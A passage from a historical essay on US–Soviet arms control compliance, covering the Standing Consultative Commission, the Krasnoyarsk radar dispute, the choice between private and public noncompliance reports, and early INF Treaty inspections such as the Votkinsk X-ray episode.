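The commissioners could write procedures and definitions when both governments wanted a clearer rule, and these could take effect the same day. Changing the number of permitted sites required a ratified protocol, and the commissioners could not decide a dispute like the one over Article V. They could draft the details on theatre defences only after the two presidents had made the main concessions.

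Deciding which definitions were technical was harder. The same two offices produced the 1978 and 1997 texts, and both were called agreed statements. Commissioners brought the 1978 text into force by initialing it, while the 1997 text needed Senate approval. The 1997 text arguably did more, because it placed a class of interceptors outside the treaty's limits. But the 1978 text also helped determine which weapons counted as ABM systems, and much of the difference in how the two were approved came from Congress's closer scrutiny by the 1990s.

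Statement D was meant to settle this question in advance for new technologies. The commission could discuss them, but any limits had to be ratified. The two governments never brought a limit into force this way.

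## When the other side is in breach: the Krasnoyarsk radar

The disputes over lasers and theatre defences arose from wording that the two governments could read differently, but the dispute over a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia, did not. American analysts found the radar on satellite photographs in July 1983, and the United States raised it in the SCC that autumn. By the end of 1986 an official in Moscow had told his superiors in writing that the radar broke the ABM Treaty. The Soviet government did not admit this publicly until October 1989.

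### Why a radar's location mattered

Article VI of the treaty required new early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory and face outward. Agreed Statement F, which the negotiators attached to the treaty, banned large phased-array radars everywhere else, with a few exceptions. The American instructions for the 1988 treaty review, in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, list the exceptions. A government could put such a radar at a permitted ABM site or test range, build one anywhere to track objects in space, or build one to serve as national technical means.

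Location mattered because radars took longer to build than any other part of a missile defence, and a country that already had suitable ones could add interceptors fairly quickly, perhaps before its rival could respond. An outward-facing radar on the border can warn of an attack but cannot follow warheads once they pass behind it, whereas a radar deep inside the country can track them as they approach their targets. An inland radar might therefore handle "battle management", which the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* explains as working out where each warhead is heading and which interceptors to fire. The siting rule also made cheating easier to detect early, since analysts could see a huge building going up in a forbidden place years before the radar worked.

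The radar stood at Abalakovo, north of Krasnoyarsk. American photo analysts described it in the National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Abalakovo Phased-Array Radar Facility, USSR* (1984), a secret report later declassified with deletions. They put it about 760 kilometres from the nearest border. It faced northeast, where the Soviet frontier was 4,600 kilometres away. The receiver, which they expected to rise to 86 metres, stood 840 metres from a smaller transmitter. From the progress of similar sites, they estimated that work had begun two to two and a half years before they noticed it.

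The analysts also concluded that the radar was for early warning. Its antennas leaned back at 20 degrees, like those of other Soviet early-warning radars, which watched the sky from the horizon upwards. An older type of Soviet satellite-tracking radar, by contrast, used antennas at four different angles to cover the whole sky. The new radar also closely resembled four others that the analysts considered early-warning radars, and it filled a gap in Soviet coverage.

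Others feared that the radar could be the "battle manager" of a nationwide defence, as the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* reported. This was unlikely on technical grounds. In *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (2002), Podvig gives the wavelength of this type of radar as 1.5 to 2 metres, against about 0.1 metres for the older radars of Moscow's missile defence. Radars with longer wavelengths track less precisely and are more easily blinded by nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere. But the United States did not have to prove that the radar could manage a battle, because an early-warning radar in that place, facing that way, broke the rule.

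### Why the Soviet Union built it there

According to Podvig, the Soviet government approved the radar in September 1979 as part of a plan to modernise its warning network. That same month, Graybeal told American senators that the SCC worked well.

Michael Krepon explains in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019) that a lawful site such as Norilsk, in the far north, had brutal weather and nothing to support construction. After long internal debate, Defence Minister Dmitri Ustinov (not the SCC commissioner of the same surname) and the General Staff chose Krasnoyarsk. "The economic rationale proved the determining factor," wrote Savelyev and Detinov, two former Soviet arms control experts whose book Krepon quotes. They added that nobody had foreseen such serious political trouble.

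They were writing after the Soviet collapse, when a story about saving money was less damaging than one about preparing a nationwide defence. But CIA analysts had reached the same conclusion by June 1986, in an internal paper that the agency declassified in 2000 (Hoffman 2010, *The Glasnost tours*). The analysts thought that the radar was meant to close a gap in early warning, and that the Soviets had put it in the wrong place because the site was near transport and would save money.

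Soviet officials knew about the rule, and Podvig writes that they hoped to avoid a conflict with the treaty by classifying the radar as a space-tracking one. This was partly true, because the Soviet military would certainly have used it to track satellites as well. The label was also hard to disprove, because the treaty did not specify how to tell the two kinds of radar apart. In the State Department's 1988 *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, American negotiators blamed the Soviet "cover story" on the failure to agree on criteria in 1972, and warned that the problem would recur if the two sides again failed to agree on them.

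The site also had a military disadvantage. American analysts calculated that a radar on the northeastern border would have given the Soviets six more minutes of warning. The gap may not have been very dangerous, though. Podvig argues that the only American missiles that could exploit it were Trident I missiles on submarines in the Pacific, which were poorly suited to a disarming first strike. Russia still wanted a radar in the area after the treaty ended. A newer radar at nearby Yeniseysk went on duty in December 2017, and *Early warning*, an online survey of the Russian network, lists it as operational in 2026.

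### Denial in the commission

The only detailed account of the first exchange in the SCC comes from a leak. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) quoted a secret US government report that officials had given to the Washington Times. General Ellis, the American commissioner, told General Starodubov that the radar violated the treaty and asked the Soviet Union to stop building it until the two sides had settled the matter. Starodubov refused and called the charge "groundless".

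Starodubov said that the radar's specific task was to track objects in space. He said it would follow the flights and landings of manned Soviet spacecraft launched from Tyuratam and Plesetsk, and would help check whether both countries were keeping their obligations in space. Ellis answered that the radar's location and orientation kept it from tracking those spacecraft as they entered orbit or landed. He saw no use for it in future manned flights and no meaningful use in verifying American compliance. He added that it looked like radars the Soviets had identified as early-warning radars, and that it filled an obvious gap in their coverage.

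The two sides were still repeating these arguments five years later. By then the Soviets had also suggested that the radar could electronically steer its beam away from the angle its face was built for. The Americans replied that the face was still best suited to watching the horizon. They conceded that the radar might, though only infrequently, track some satellites in medium and high orbits, but said other Soviet radars could do this better.

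Ellis's request for a pause was sensible because the buildings were only partly finished, and stopping in 1983 would have made it easier for Moscow to give way later. But the commission had no power to order a halt while it discussed a complaint, and the Soviets kept building for four more years.

Some American experts still thought the matter was open. In *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984), the Federation of American Scientists wrote that the dispute depended on how one interpreted Soviet intent. That was a fair description of what outsiders could prove at the time. But over the next few years, prominent supporters of arms control also rejected the Soviet explanation, including Gerard Smith, who had negotiated the ABM Treaty.

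### Thule and Fylingdales

The Soviets answered with complaints of their own. According to Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating*, they objected to two new American early-warning radars in Texas and Georgia, whose field of view covered much of the United States. The complaint was weak because both radars stood on the edge of the country, as the treaty required.

The Soviets had a better case against Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales Moor in England. The United States had early-warning radars at both sites when it signed the treaty, which let it keep them. Those radars used fixed antennas and rotating dishes. In July 1983, the same month analysts discovered the Siberian radar, the US Air Force ordered a large phased-array radar for Thule. It began operating in 1987, with two faces covering 240 degrees. Work began in 1989 on a three-faced radar at Fylingdales that would cover every direction.

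Washington argued that it was only modernising existing stations. The treaty did not forbid modernising early-warning radars, and the SCC had agreed that either side could replace an old ABM radar with a new one. Moscow replied that these were new radars of a type the treaty specially restricted, and that neither site was on the edge of the United States. Schwartz, an American analyst, made the same point in the Christian Science Monitor's *Updating radars violates treaty* (1986), saying that Greenland was not "by the furthest stretch of the imagination" the edge of US territory. He also argued that the radars broke the ban on putting ABM components abroad. This was less convincing, because the treaty counted a radar as an ABM component only if a country had built or tested it for that role.

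The text favours the Soviet Union. Statement F banned every large phased-array radar that did not fit an exception, and the early-warning exception covered only radars on a country's own periphery. The right to modernise an old radar does not obviously include replacing it with a kind that the treaty bans at that site. In April 1980 the US Air Force told Congress that it had decided against phased-array radars at the two stations, partly because they might conflict with the treaty. Smith and two other members of his negotiating team, Raymond Garthoff and the legal adviser John Rhinelander, thought the new radars were probably violations, but Graybeal defended the radars.

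The two radars did little damage to the treaty's purpose, because stations so far from the United States could do little to help defend the country. Even so, the Thule radar caused trouble with Denmark, a US ally, where it became a major political issue, particularly in early 1987 (Fischer 1993, *The Modernization of the US Radar Installation at Thule, Greenland*).

In October 1985 Moscow offered to stop work at Krasnoyarsk if the United States gave up both projects. Washington refused. Moscow had turned a plausible complaint into a bargaining chip, and the American government never had to answer it on its merits. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze asked Secretary of State George Shultz for access to the Greenland radar, arguing that Moscow had already shown Krasnoyarsk to American visitors. Washington eventually agreed,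 in February 1990, to let Soviet experts visit the two stations.

### What Soviet officials told one another

In November 1986 Robert Gates, the deputy director of the CIA, accused the Soviet Union in a speech of violating the ABM Treaty at Krasnoyarsk. Vitaly Katayev, deputy head of the defence department of the Communist Party's Central Committee, reviewed the speech point by point for his superiors. The radar, Katayev (1986) wrote on 24 December, "indeed contradicts the Article 6B of the ABM Treaty", because its antenna faced inward over Soviet territory. He noted that Soviet officials had given the Americans numerous explanations about tracking objects in space, and that the Americans disputed them. Katayev's working papers are now at the Hoover Institution in California.

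Soviet officials continued their denials but became less secretive. Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who advised Gorbachev, had asked in February 1987 to show Americans a secret test range, and the Central Committee had refused. In September he won permission to take three members of Congress, their staff and several journalists to Krasnoyarsk. The visitors took more than a thousand photographs without interference. They found shoddy, unfinished buildings with ordinary windows and an outside power supply, which would have been odd choices for a radar meant to direct a nuclear battle. The Los Angeles Times' *Puzzle at Krasnoyarsk* reported that Soviet officials who spoke privately about the radar called it an embarrassment, and raised the possibility that the tour was a way to acknowledge a mistake without saying so.

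On 23 October 1987 Gorbachev told Shultz that the Soviet Union would stop building the Krasnoyarsk radar for a year. Shultz replied that the United States would accept only its dismantling. A month later Shevardnadze, the defence minister, the head of the KGB and three other senior officials signed a memorandum, which the National Security Archive has published as *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. They suggested a longer halt if the Americans would stop work at Fylingdales and agree to talks. As a last resort, they suggested dismantling the radar's equipment if both countries promised not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty for ten years.

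Katayev had written that the radar was a violation. The signatories did not say this, and were instead working out what the Soviet Union could get in exchange for the radar. A ten-year promise would have made it harder for the United States to deploy the space-based defences that Reagan wanted, and Moscow cared more about those defences than about one unfinished radar.

In July 1988 the Foreign Ministry's chief arms control official, Viktor Karpov, made much the same offer in public. He had served on the first Soviet delegation to the SCC. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility* reports that he promised to dismantle the radar verifiably if the United States agreed to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years. He did not mention Thule or Fylingdales. He insisted that the radar was for tracking objects in space and broke no rule.

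### The 1988 review and the admission

Reagan's advisers spent that summer arguing over whether to call the radar a "material breach", a violation serious enough to let the United States suspend or leave the treaty. The Pentagon's civilian leaders, the CIA and the arms control agency supported doing so because they feared that the Soviets could quickly fit equipment into the buildings, and did not want Moscow to profit from breaking the rules. The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department disagreed, pointing out that the United States had no forbidden project it wanted to start, whereas the Soviets could build a nationwide defence fairly soon if the treaty ended. Reagan postponed the decision, told his officials to press the issue at the treaty's five-year review in August, and ordered a study of possible responses.

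The American delegates arrived in Geneva with instructions to demand that the Soviets demolish both buildings and blow up the foundations. They had to reject any trade for the radars at Thule and Fylingdales and any offer merely to remove equipment. They could report other new proposals to Washington but not bargain over them.

The administration also wanted to skip the SCC's second session that year, although the 1972 Memorandum required two. It reasoned that the review made another meeting unnecessary and that both sides could agree to hold fewer. If the Soviets agreed to demolish the radar, however, the delegates could suggest an autumn session to resolve other complaints. The administration was treating a commission meeting partly as a reward for settling the dispute.

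Early in the review, Karpov had lunch alone with Burns, the head of the American delegation. According to Burns, Karpov said that the Soviets recognised the radar was in the wrong location and were ready to remove every function except space tracking. This account is third-hand, from a White House official's message quoted in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, but it agrees with what Katayev had written.

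The review ended without a settlement. On 31 August the United States said that it would "have to consider declaring this continuing violation a material breach". It added that even a complete halt to construction would not correct the violation, and that no new agreement on strategic weapons was possible while the radar stood.

In private the Americans were somewhat more flexible. Shultz and Shevardnadze discussed several solutions, which Shultz's advisers Nitze and Timbie summarised in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*. One was to dismantle the radar and perhaps build a space facility on the site. Another was to dismantle it while the United States expressed satisfaction with the ABM Treaty but did not commit to staying in it. Nitze and Timbie thought the most plausible outcome was that the Soviets would dismantle the radar and save some of their investment for another use. Gorbachev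 had already proposed turning the site into an international space research centre.

Moscow kept asking for something in return until the following year. In May 1989 it reportedly offered to dismantle the whole radar if the United States kept to the narrow reading of the treaty, but the new Bush administration refused. That September, Shevardnadze met Secretary of State James Baker in Wyoming. He told Baker that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar, and that the Soviet Union had put it there for convenience and to save money and would dismantle it without conditions.

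In October Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation of the treaty. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact* reports his explanation that the leadership had taken four years to "sort out matters with this station". Hoffman calls a similar claim in the speech dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the November 1987 memorandum. His signature proves that he knew about the dispute and the plans for a trade, though not that he had seen Katayev's note. But the Central Committee's staff had established the breach nearly three years before the speech, so the leaders could have known by then if they had asked.

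### Why it took six years

One explanation is that the SCC was the wrong place to deal with a deliberate breach. The commission worked best when one government did not understand what the other was doing, or when the other could easily stop. American analysts understood the radar within months, and the people who had chosen the site far outranked Starodubov, who could only repeat the official story. The Soviet concessions came from Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and the Foreign Ministry. The 1987 memorandum even proposed leaving the other American accusations to the SCC to keep them off the summit agenda.

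This explains why the two governments settled the matter elsewhere, but a dispute could drag on in any forum if one side had much to lose by giving way. Another complaint from the same years was resolved more quickly. In 1987 Soviet crews moved parts of dismantled ABM radars from a test range to an electronics plant at Gomel, in Belarus. The United States called this illegal deployment, partly because the Soviets had also built a base for one of the radars. Moscow denied any violation but let American officials inspect the parts that December. It offered to destroy them in October 1988, agreed on procedures in December and finished destroying them that winter. The leaders in Moscow were the same, and Washington had also made this accusation publicly, before its inspectors arrived. The main difference was that the Soviets gave up only some old radar parts at Gomel.

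A second explanation is publicity. From January 1984 the Reagan administration accused Moscow in reports to Congress, and a government finds it harder to back down after denying something in public. Karpov's behaviour in 1988 supports this, since he conceded over lunch in August what he had denied to reporters in July. But Starodubov had rejected the complaint in a private meeting before the first of those reports appeared, so publicity did not cause the original denial. Publicity may even have helped later. Both houses of Congress voted almost unanimously to call the radar a violation, and the Bush administration believed these votes had done much to persuade Moscow. Karpov also made his July offer while newspapers were reporting that Reagan might declare a material breach.

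More evidence supports the change of leadership as an explanation. Dmitri Ustinov died in December 1984, and Gorbachev took power the following March. The first Soviet offer came seven months later, and nobody in the earlier leadership is known to have made one. A visit by members of Congress to a secret radar would have been hard to imagine under Brezhnev. Still, Gorbachev took more than four years to give up the radar, and for most of that time his officials knew it was illegal.

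The best explanation for those years is that Moscow was holding out for concessions, first on the American radars, then a promise to observe the ABM Treaty for ten years, then acceptance of the narrow reading. The United States refused each time because it did not want to reward a government for ending a violation and wanted to keep its options open on missile defence. Gorbachev gave way when he wanted a START agreement more than anything he could still get for the radar. Some of the delay was therefore an American choice, since Washington could have tested Karpov's offer in 1988 by promising to observe the treaty for nine or ten years. It stayed in the treaty for almost fourteen anyway.

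## Keeping complaints private or publishing them

The dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar became public in January 1984, when Reagan reported the radar to Congress. Ten years earlier, the United States had published nothing about Soviet compliance. Officials, senators and the Soviet government disagreed at each step about how much to tell the public.

### From secret briefings to a public paper

At first only Congress was officially told anything, and only in secret, through the six committees that received the SCC's agreed understandings. The secrecy complied with Regulation 8, the commission's privacy rule, but it put senators in an odd position. Senator Percy told the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations in 1979 that they had to form a judgement and then "try to convince our constituents that we are convinced".

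The secrecy soon broke down. Before the special session of early 1975, several widely read American publications ran articles about the violations that the commissioners were supposedly going to discuss. The publications claimed to have accurate intelligence and tended to treat the violations as proved. Soviet officials complained and seemed most worried by articles that might appear to have the US government's approval. The Americans accepted that privacy was useful and speculation harmful, but said that the public also needed adequate information.

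In February 1978 the Carter administration published a paper on compliance with SALT I, apparently the report that Secretary of State Cyrus Vance sent to the committee that month. The Soviets protested in March, and the administration explained why it thought the public should have the information. They had not formally raised the matter again by July 1979, when the State Department published its account of all fourteen questions. The edited transcript of that autumn's secret hearing came out on 7 November.

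By then the critics had been arguing their case publicly for some time. Melvin Laird, a former defence secretary, had accused the Soviets of flagrant violations in *Reader's Digest*. Graybeal thought one of his articles "stretched the facts considerably". On a visit to Moscow, Percy had handed Brezhnev an earlier Laird article, which he said had sold 25 million copies, and asked for an answer. Two Soviet writers, Georgi Arbatov and G. A. Zhukov, replied to Laird, pointing out that the two countries had set up the SCC to resolve such questions. Readers could not consult the SCC's proceedings to see whether it had resolved them.

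### Why the commissioners wanted privacy

Buchheim's main argument was that privacy let the two sides speak bluntly. He said Americans were preoccupied with catching the Soviets cheating, and the Soviets were just as preoccupied with Americans "forever going around the world calling them liars and cheats". In a confidential meeting the Soviets would tolerate being spoken to in almost any way, and the word "cheating" did come up in the SCC, but they reacted badly to such language "out in the street". He expected the Soviets to behave fairly well if Americans tempered their public statements.

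Graybeal emphasised that privacy let a commissioner raise an ambiguous situation without outsiders immediately concluding that there was a violation and that the agreements were "coming unglued". Privacy also made it easier for a government to stop a disputed practice. The Soviets had stopped using the SA-5 radar during missile tests, and the Americans had given up their shelters over Minuteman silos, without either admitting fault. If the accusations had been public, stopping would have looked like an admission of guilt. Alexei Arbatov, Georgi's son, likewise wanted technical misunderstandings kept out of politics.

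The commissioners did not want to keep everything secret forever. Graybeal recommended privacy "while the issues are under consideration" and thought the government should reconsider publishing the results. He also wanted the public to have confidence in American monitoring, but he considered protecting intelligence sources more important.

The cases of the 1970s support well the claim that privacy leaves governments room to retreat. Its effect on candour is harder to judge. Governments could speak candidly in private, but they did not always do so. General Starodubov, for example, gave the Americans the cover story about the Krasnoyarsk radar in a closed meeting.

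### Reagan's first term

The new Reagan administration saw early on that complaints had a public use. In February 1981 Carnes Lord, of the National Security Council staff, wrote that stressing compliance had "potentially great propaganda benefits" because it would help the United States get off the defensive about arms control. He also thought that quick action would satisfy important groups at home and show Moscow that the administration was serious. His memorandum is in the Reagan Library's *SALT (Strategic Arms Limitation Talks)*, a file of declassified papers. The file also shows that the administration's first decision about the SCC was to postpone a meeting.

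The commission was due to meet on 25 March. On 9 March Secretary of State Alexander Haig asked Reagan to postpone the session until 27 May. The administration had not decided whether to keep observing the 1972 agreements, and Haig saw no sense in attending its first formal meeting with the Soviets on SALT without a position.

Two other members of the Council staff, Robert Schweitzer and Sven Kraemer, wanted the session to go ahead. They warned that Congress and the allies would see a postponement as a step away from arms control, just as Reagan was asking for a much larger defence budget. They suggested that the American delegate attend, read two statements of concern, each a few sentences long, and propose a special session three or four months later, when the policy reviews would be ready. Their plan was probably better, because it kept the agreed date, committed the administration to nothing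 and gained more time than Haig's proposal.

Richard Allen, the national security adviser, put their objections to Reagan on 17 March but "regrettably" advised him to postpone the private meeting. Allen explained that he had taken into account a leak to the newspaper columnists Evans and Novak, who had reported the disagreement inside the administration. The leak seems to have helped delay the meeting. At least one senior American delegate was already in Geneva.

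When the session finally opened, the administration took some of its complaints outside the SCC. On 4 June the US embassy in Moscow was preparing to raise compliance issues with a Soviet deputy foreign minister. It asked Washington whether the Soviets had ever formally rejected the 1972 American statement on heavy missiles, which was the basis of the old complaint about the SS-19. According to Everard, Richard Burt of the State Department kept the SS-19 out of the SCC to avoid souring the discussions there.

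Those discussions went badly anyway. In October 1981 the Soviets told the commission that they had placed their large phased-array radars according to "technical and practical considerations". In September 1982 the Americans charged that the Soviet Union had secretly deployed SS-16 missiles, which SALT II banned by name, at Plesetsk in northern Russia. The Soviets replied that they had not deployed the missile and were not producing it, and that no clause of SALT II applied to it. The two sides deadlocked and adjourned until December.

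The United States and the Soviet Union signed no agreement in the SCC during Reagan's first term. Everard, an open critic of the administration, blames its unwillingness to use the commission properly. The postponement and the use of the embassy support his view, but the Soviet answer on the SS-16 would have given any American commissioner little to work with.

### The noncompliance reports

Congress gave the administration a reason to publish its complaints. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act for fiscal year 1984 required the president to report on "the compliance or noncompliance of the Soviet Union with existing arms control agreements". McClure (1984), an Idaho Republican who opposed the SALT treaties, quotes this passage in his statement to the Senate, *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements*. Reagan sent his first report in January 1984, and its title mentioned only noncompliance.

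The report covered seven issues. For each, the public summary stated the Soviet obligation and gave a finding that indicated how sure the government was. It also separated legal obligations from political commitments. This distinction mattered for SALT II because both governments had promised to observe the treaty, but the United States had said in 1981 that it would not ratify it.

Three years later Reagan reviewed the findings in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, a secret presidential order that is now declassified. The table compares the two sets of findings.

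| Issue | January 1984 | February 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, toxin and chemical weapons | Violation | Violation; no confirmed attacks in 1986 |
| Poor notice of a 1981 military exercise | Violation of a political commitment | Unchanged |
| Krasnoyarsk radar | Almost certain violation | Violation |
| Coding of missile test data | Violation | Left out after the US abandoned SALT II |
| SS-25 missile | Probable violation of the limit on new types | Left out for the same reason |
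| SS-16 missile | Probable violation | Left out for the same reason |
| Nuclear tests above 150 kilotons | Likely violation | Unchanged, pending better estimates |

Only the radar, the two missiles and the coding of test data were matters for the SCC. The others came under separate agreements.

Moscow answered on 28 January with a diplomatic note, which the newspaper *Izvestia* printed two days later. McClure counted at least twenty charges in it. The two sides had already discussed several of these at length in the SCC, including those about the Minuteman shelters and the radar on Shemya Island. Everard criticises the Reagan administration for reviving settled questions as violations, and the Soviets did the same in this note.

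The note also accused the United States of systematically breaking the confidentiality of compliance discussions. The US government replied that it was not publishing the commission's proceedings and that press stories did not mean its policy had changed. The distinction between publishing findings and publishing proceedings was a fair reading of the privacy rule, but it was less convincing a year later, when the *Washington Times* printed the American and Soviet commissioners' arguments over Krasnoyarsk from a leaked government report.

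Further reports in February and December 1985 updated the original seven issues and added six. A committee of outside advisers to the president produced its own report, which revived the complaint about the SS-19. The government's reports continued through the end of the Cold War, and Congress later required them annually. In 2023 the State Department used a report to Congress to announce that Russia was not complying with New START.

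In his directive, Reagan wrote that the United States had pressed its concerns in the SCC and through other diplomatic channels, and that he had raised them himself with Gorbachev at Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986. The public version of the 1987 report was to contain only issues that the United States had already raised with Moscow. A classified version covered everything the administration had analysed, and officials used it to brief Congress and the allies. The Soviets therefore had a chance to answer each charge in private before it was published, although the United States did not wait until private talks had conclusively succeeded or failed.

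The directive also lists four aims for briefing Congress, the allies and the public. Officials were to spread knowledge of Soviet violations, keep up pressure on Moscow to correct them, build support for an American response, and draw attention to the need for better verification in future treaties. Three of these aims concerned opinion in the West, and a private commission could not have served them.

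Reagan also used the findings to justify a change of policy. In May 1986 he announced that the United States would stop observing the SALT limits on offensive weapons, mainly, he wrote, because of the pattern of Soviet noncompliance. The Soviets asked for a special session of the SCC, which met in July. The Americans promised not to deploy more strategic missiles and bombers, or more missile warheads, than the Soviet Union, as long as the threat did not change significantly. They proposed mutual restraint, and the Soviets refused.

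### Why the critics wanted publication

McClure opened his Senate statement with an example from the 1930s. In November 1934 Winston Churchill complained that the British government had "shrunk hitherto from stating" what it knew about German rearmament, which the Treaty of Versailles forbade. He said it kept quiet because a minister who accused a great power of breaking a treaty would have to prove it and stand by the charge. McClure concluded that silence protects the violator. It also protects the silent government, because nobody can ask what it is doing about a violation it has not announced. Senator Glenn had feared the same silence after SALT II.

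This argument is strong because the commissioners' case for privacy assumes that officials will press a complaint without outside scrutiny. Graybeal was sure they would, but senators could not easily check whether they did.

Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defence, objected to the commission itself. "The SCC is a technical forum to deal with ambiguities," he said in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* (1985). "The problem is violations." He argued that the Carter administration had settled its complaints by accepting Soviet treaty violations. The newspaper found considerable support within the Reagan administration for scrapping the SCC.

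Perle was right about Krasnoyarsk, where there was little left to clarify. He was less convincing about the other complaints, because his own government had called the evidence on the SS-16 and SS-25 "somewhat ambiguous".

The dispute over the SS-25 shows how hard it could be to tell an ambiguity from a violation. SALT II let each side test and deploy one new type of light ICBM, and the Soviets had used theirs on another missile. They said the SS-25 was a modernised SS-13, which the treaty permitted if its main measurements stayed within 5 per cent of the old missile's. One of these measurements was throw-weight, roughly the weight of the warheads and the equipment that releases and aims them. The Reagan administration estimated that the SS-25's throw-weight was about 90 per cent greater than the SS-13's. A Soviet official replied at a press conference in June 1986 that the Americans had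 left some of the SS-13's equipment out of its throw-weight. The Soviets also said that the American figure for the SS-25 included instruments used only in tests.

Publication helped by letting researchers at Stanford University and the Arms Control Association, a private research group, examine the charge. The Stanford group concluded that there was "a reasonable though legalistic case" for the Soviet position and a reasonable case for the administration's. But nobody outside the Soviet Union knew the exact weights of the parts. According to the analyst Gloria Duffy, whom Everard cites, the Soviets did not supply the weights in the SCC either, and the Americans there apparently just accused the Soviets of a violation and told them to end the programme.

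The dispute over the coding of test data stalled on a problem Graybeal had foreseen in 1979. The Soviets asked which channels the Americans needed, and the Americans could not safely tell them. Neither publicity nor a private meeting could solve this problem.

Official findings did not put an end to exaggerated ones. McClure's list contained 31 Soviet violations or circumventions of the three SALT agreements, including silos that American analysts had accepted years before as genuine launch-control silos. Publishing findings also created a demand for action that the administration did not meet. Colin Gray, one of Reagan's outside advisers on arms control, said in 1985 that the government had "no business negotiating new arms control agreements" until it had a policy for dealing with cheating on the old ones. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, conceded that Soviet noncompliance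 had not yet harmed American security. When a government announces a violation and then does little about it, it strengthens the case of arms control's critics.

### Comparing private and public complaints

By a simple count, private complaints were resolved much more often than public ones. Most of the fourteen questions raised privately in the 1970s ended with an explanation, a change of conduct or a clearer rule. In 1987, after three years of public reports, Reagan wrote that the Soviet Union had failed to correct its violations. This was slightly overstated, because his own directive acknowledged that the Soviets had given the required notice of their large military exercises since 1981. But the three missile complaints and Krasnoyarsk were still unresolved.

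The count is misleading because the published complaints were mostly the hardest to settle. The administration published only issues it had already raised with Moscow, and a complaint that the Soviets had settled quickly would have had little place in a report on continuing violations. The Soviets could switch off an SA-5 radar while losing almost nothing, but giving up the SS-25 would have meant losing a new mobile missile, and they would probably have refused to do that in private as well.

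The complaints were also not completely private. The newspaper articles of early 1975 appeared just before the United States complained about the SA-5 radar, and the Soviets stopped using it in tests within weeks of the complaint. Buchheim and Graybeal credited quiet discussion for the change, but the articles may have warned Moscow that the matter could become a scandal.

Politics had also changed by 1984. The Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, SALT II had failed in the Senate, and some American officials responsible for compliance wanted to abolish the commission. Any of these could have made complaints harder to settle, even if the complaints had stayed private.

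A fair test of the two approaches would need two similar complaints from the same years, one published and one kept private. The closest case is a single complaint that the United States pursued both ways, about Soviet air-defence radars operating during missile tests. In June 1985, when the public accusations were already well under way, the commissioners signed a stricter rule against this practice, so publicity had not made private agreement impossible. Despite this agreement, the administration published a finding that December that the Soviets had probably broken the treaty's ban on testing air-defence equipment in an ABM mode. It repeated the finding in 1987, partly because Moscow had not fully met its concerns.

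## Calling a commission late: the INF Treaty and the 9M729 missile

Reagan signed the INF Treaty in the same year that he repeated those findings. The treaty allowed inspections of missile bases and let each country keep a permanent team outside the gates of one of the other's factories. Its commission, the SVC, opened its first session on 6 June 1988, five days after the treaty took effect, and had met 29 times by the end of 2003. It then did not meet for thirteen years, during which Russia developed the missile that led the United States to leave the treaty.

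### Questions from the inspectors

The first session lasted nearly six weeks. According to an official American history of the inspections, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, the delegates agreed to use provisional inspection procedures because the inspectors could not wait for final ones. The two countries carried out more than 200 inspections that summer and autumn. In December the chief delegates, Steven Steiner and Mikhail Strel'tsov, signed a memorandum on how the SVC would work. They kept much of the SCC's pattern but made agreed documents public unless both sides wanted them secret. Unlike the SCC, the SVC had no guaranteed yearly sessions, but this made little difference while inspectors kept finding problems to discuss.

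In December 1989 the SVC produced a long Memorandum of Agreement on inspections, with rules on matters ranging from advance notice to the inspectors' meals. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes one of the memorandum's procedures. The Soviet Union was converting some bases from the banned SS-20 missile to the permitted SS-25, and Americans worried that an SS-25's sealed canister might hide an SS-20. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors measured the neutrons coming through the canister and compared them with earlier readings from known missiles. If the readings differed by more than 50 per cent, Soviet crews had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random and look inside it.

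Most of the early complaints were minor. Hafemeister (2005), in *Presidential Report to the Congress*, excerpts a 1993 US government paper that lists six Soviet violations from the treaty's first years. Inspectors found two SS-12 missiles that the Soviets should already have moved from a base, and some SS-20s parked just outside the sites where they were to be destroyed. The Soviets also transported missiles on their launchers, which the treaty allowed only at repair and elimination facilities. They had notified the United States of nearly 200 such trips before discussions in the SVC led them to change the practice. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms control for the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, considered none of the six violations militarily significant and attributed most to sloppiness.

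### X-rays at Votkinsk

The sharpest of these early disputes concerned a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, where American inspectors watched the gate for SS-20s. They planned to use CargoScan, an X-ray machine that could measure a missile's second stage inside a railcar. Technicians installed the last equipment in January 1990, and the Americans declared the system ready. In late February, Soviet officials objected to the storage of the magnetic tapes, the joint operating procedures and the safety of the X-rays.

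On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile left the plant. The American site commander, Lieutenant Colonel Roy Peterson, asked to scan it, but the Soviets refused because they had not yet approved the scanner. By agreement, the railcar waited under constant watch in a building inside the American compound while the two governments considered the problem. On the evening of 9 March plant officials said they were taking the railcar away. Peterson declared that they were denying the United States its treaty rights, ordered photographs and asked them to open the missile's canister. They opened it. Two more missiles left that day without being scanned.

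Secretary of State Baker protested to Shevardnadze, and the governments sent experts to the factory. According to the same Federation of American Scientists history, George Look, the defence secretary's representative to the SVC, led the American group. In five days the experts agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the scans, and CargoScan was working by the end of March. In the *Moscow Times*, Lifflander (2015) called the episode a rare low point in carrying out the treaty.

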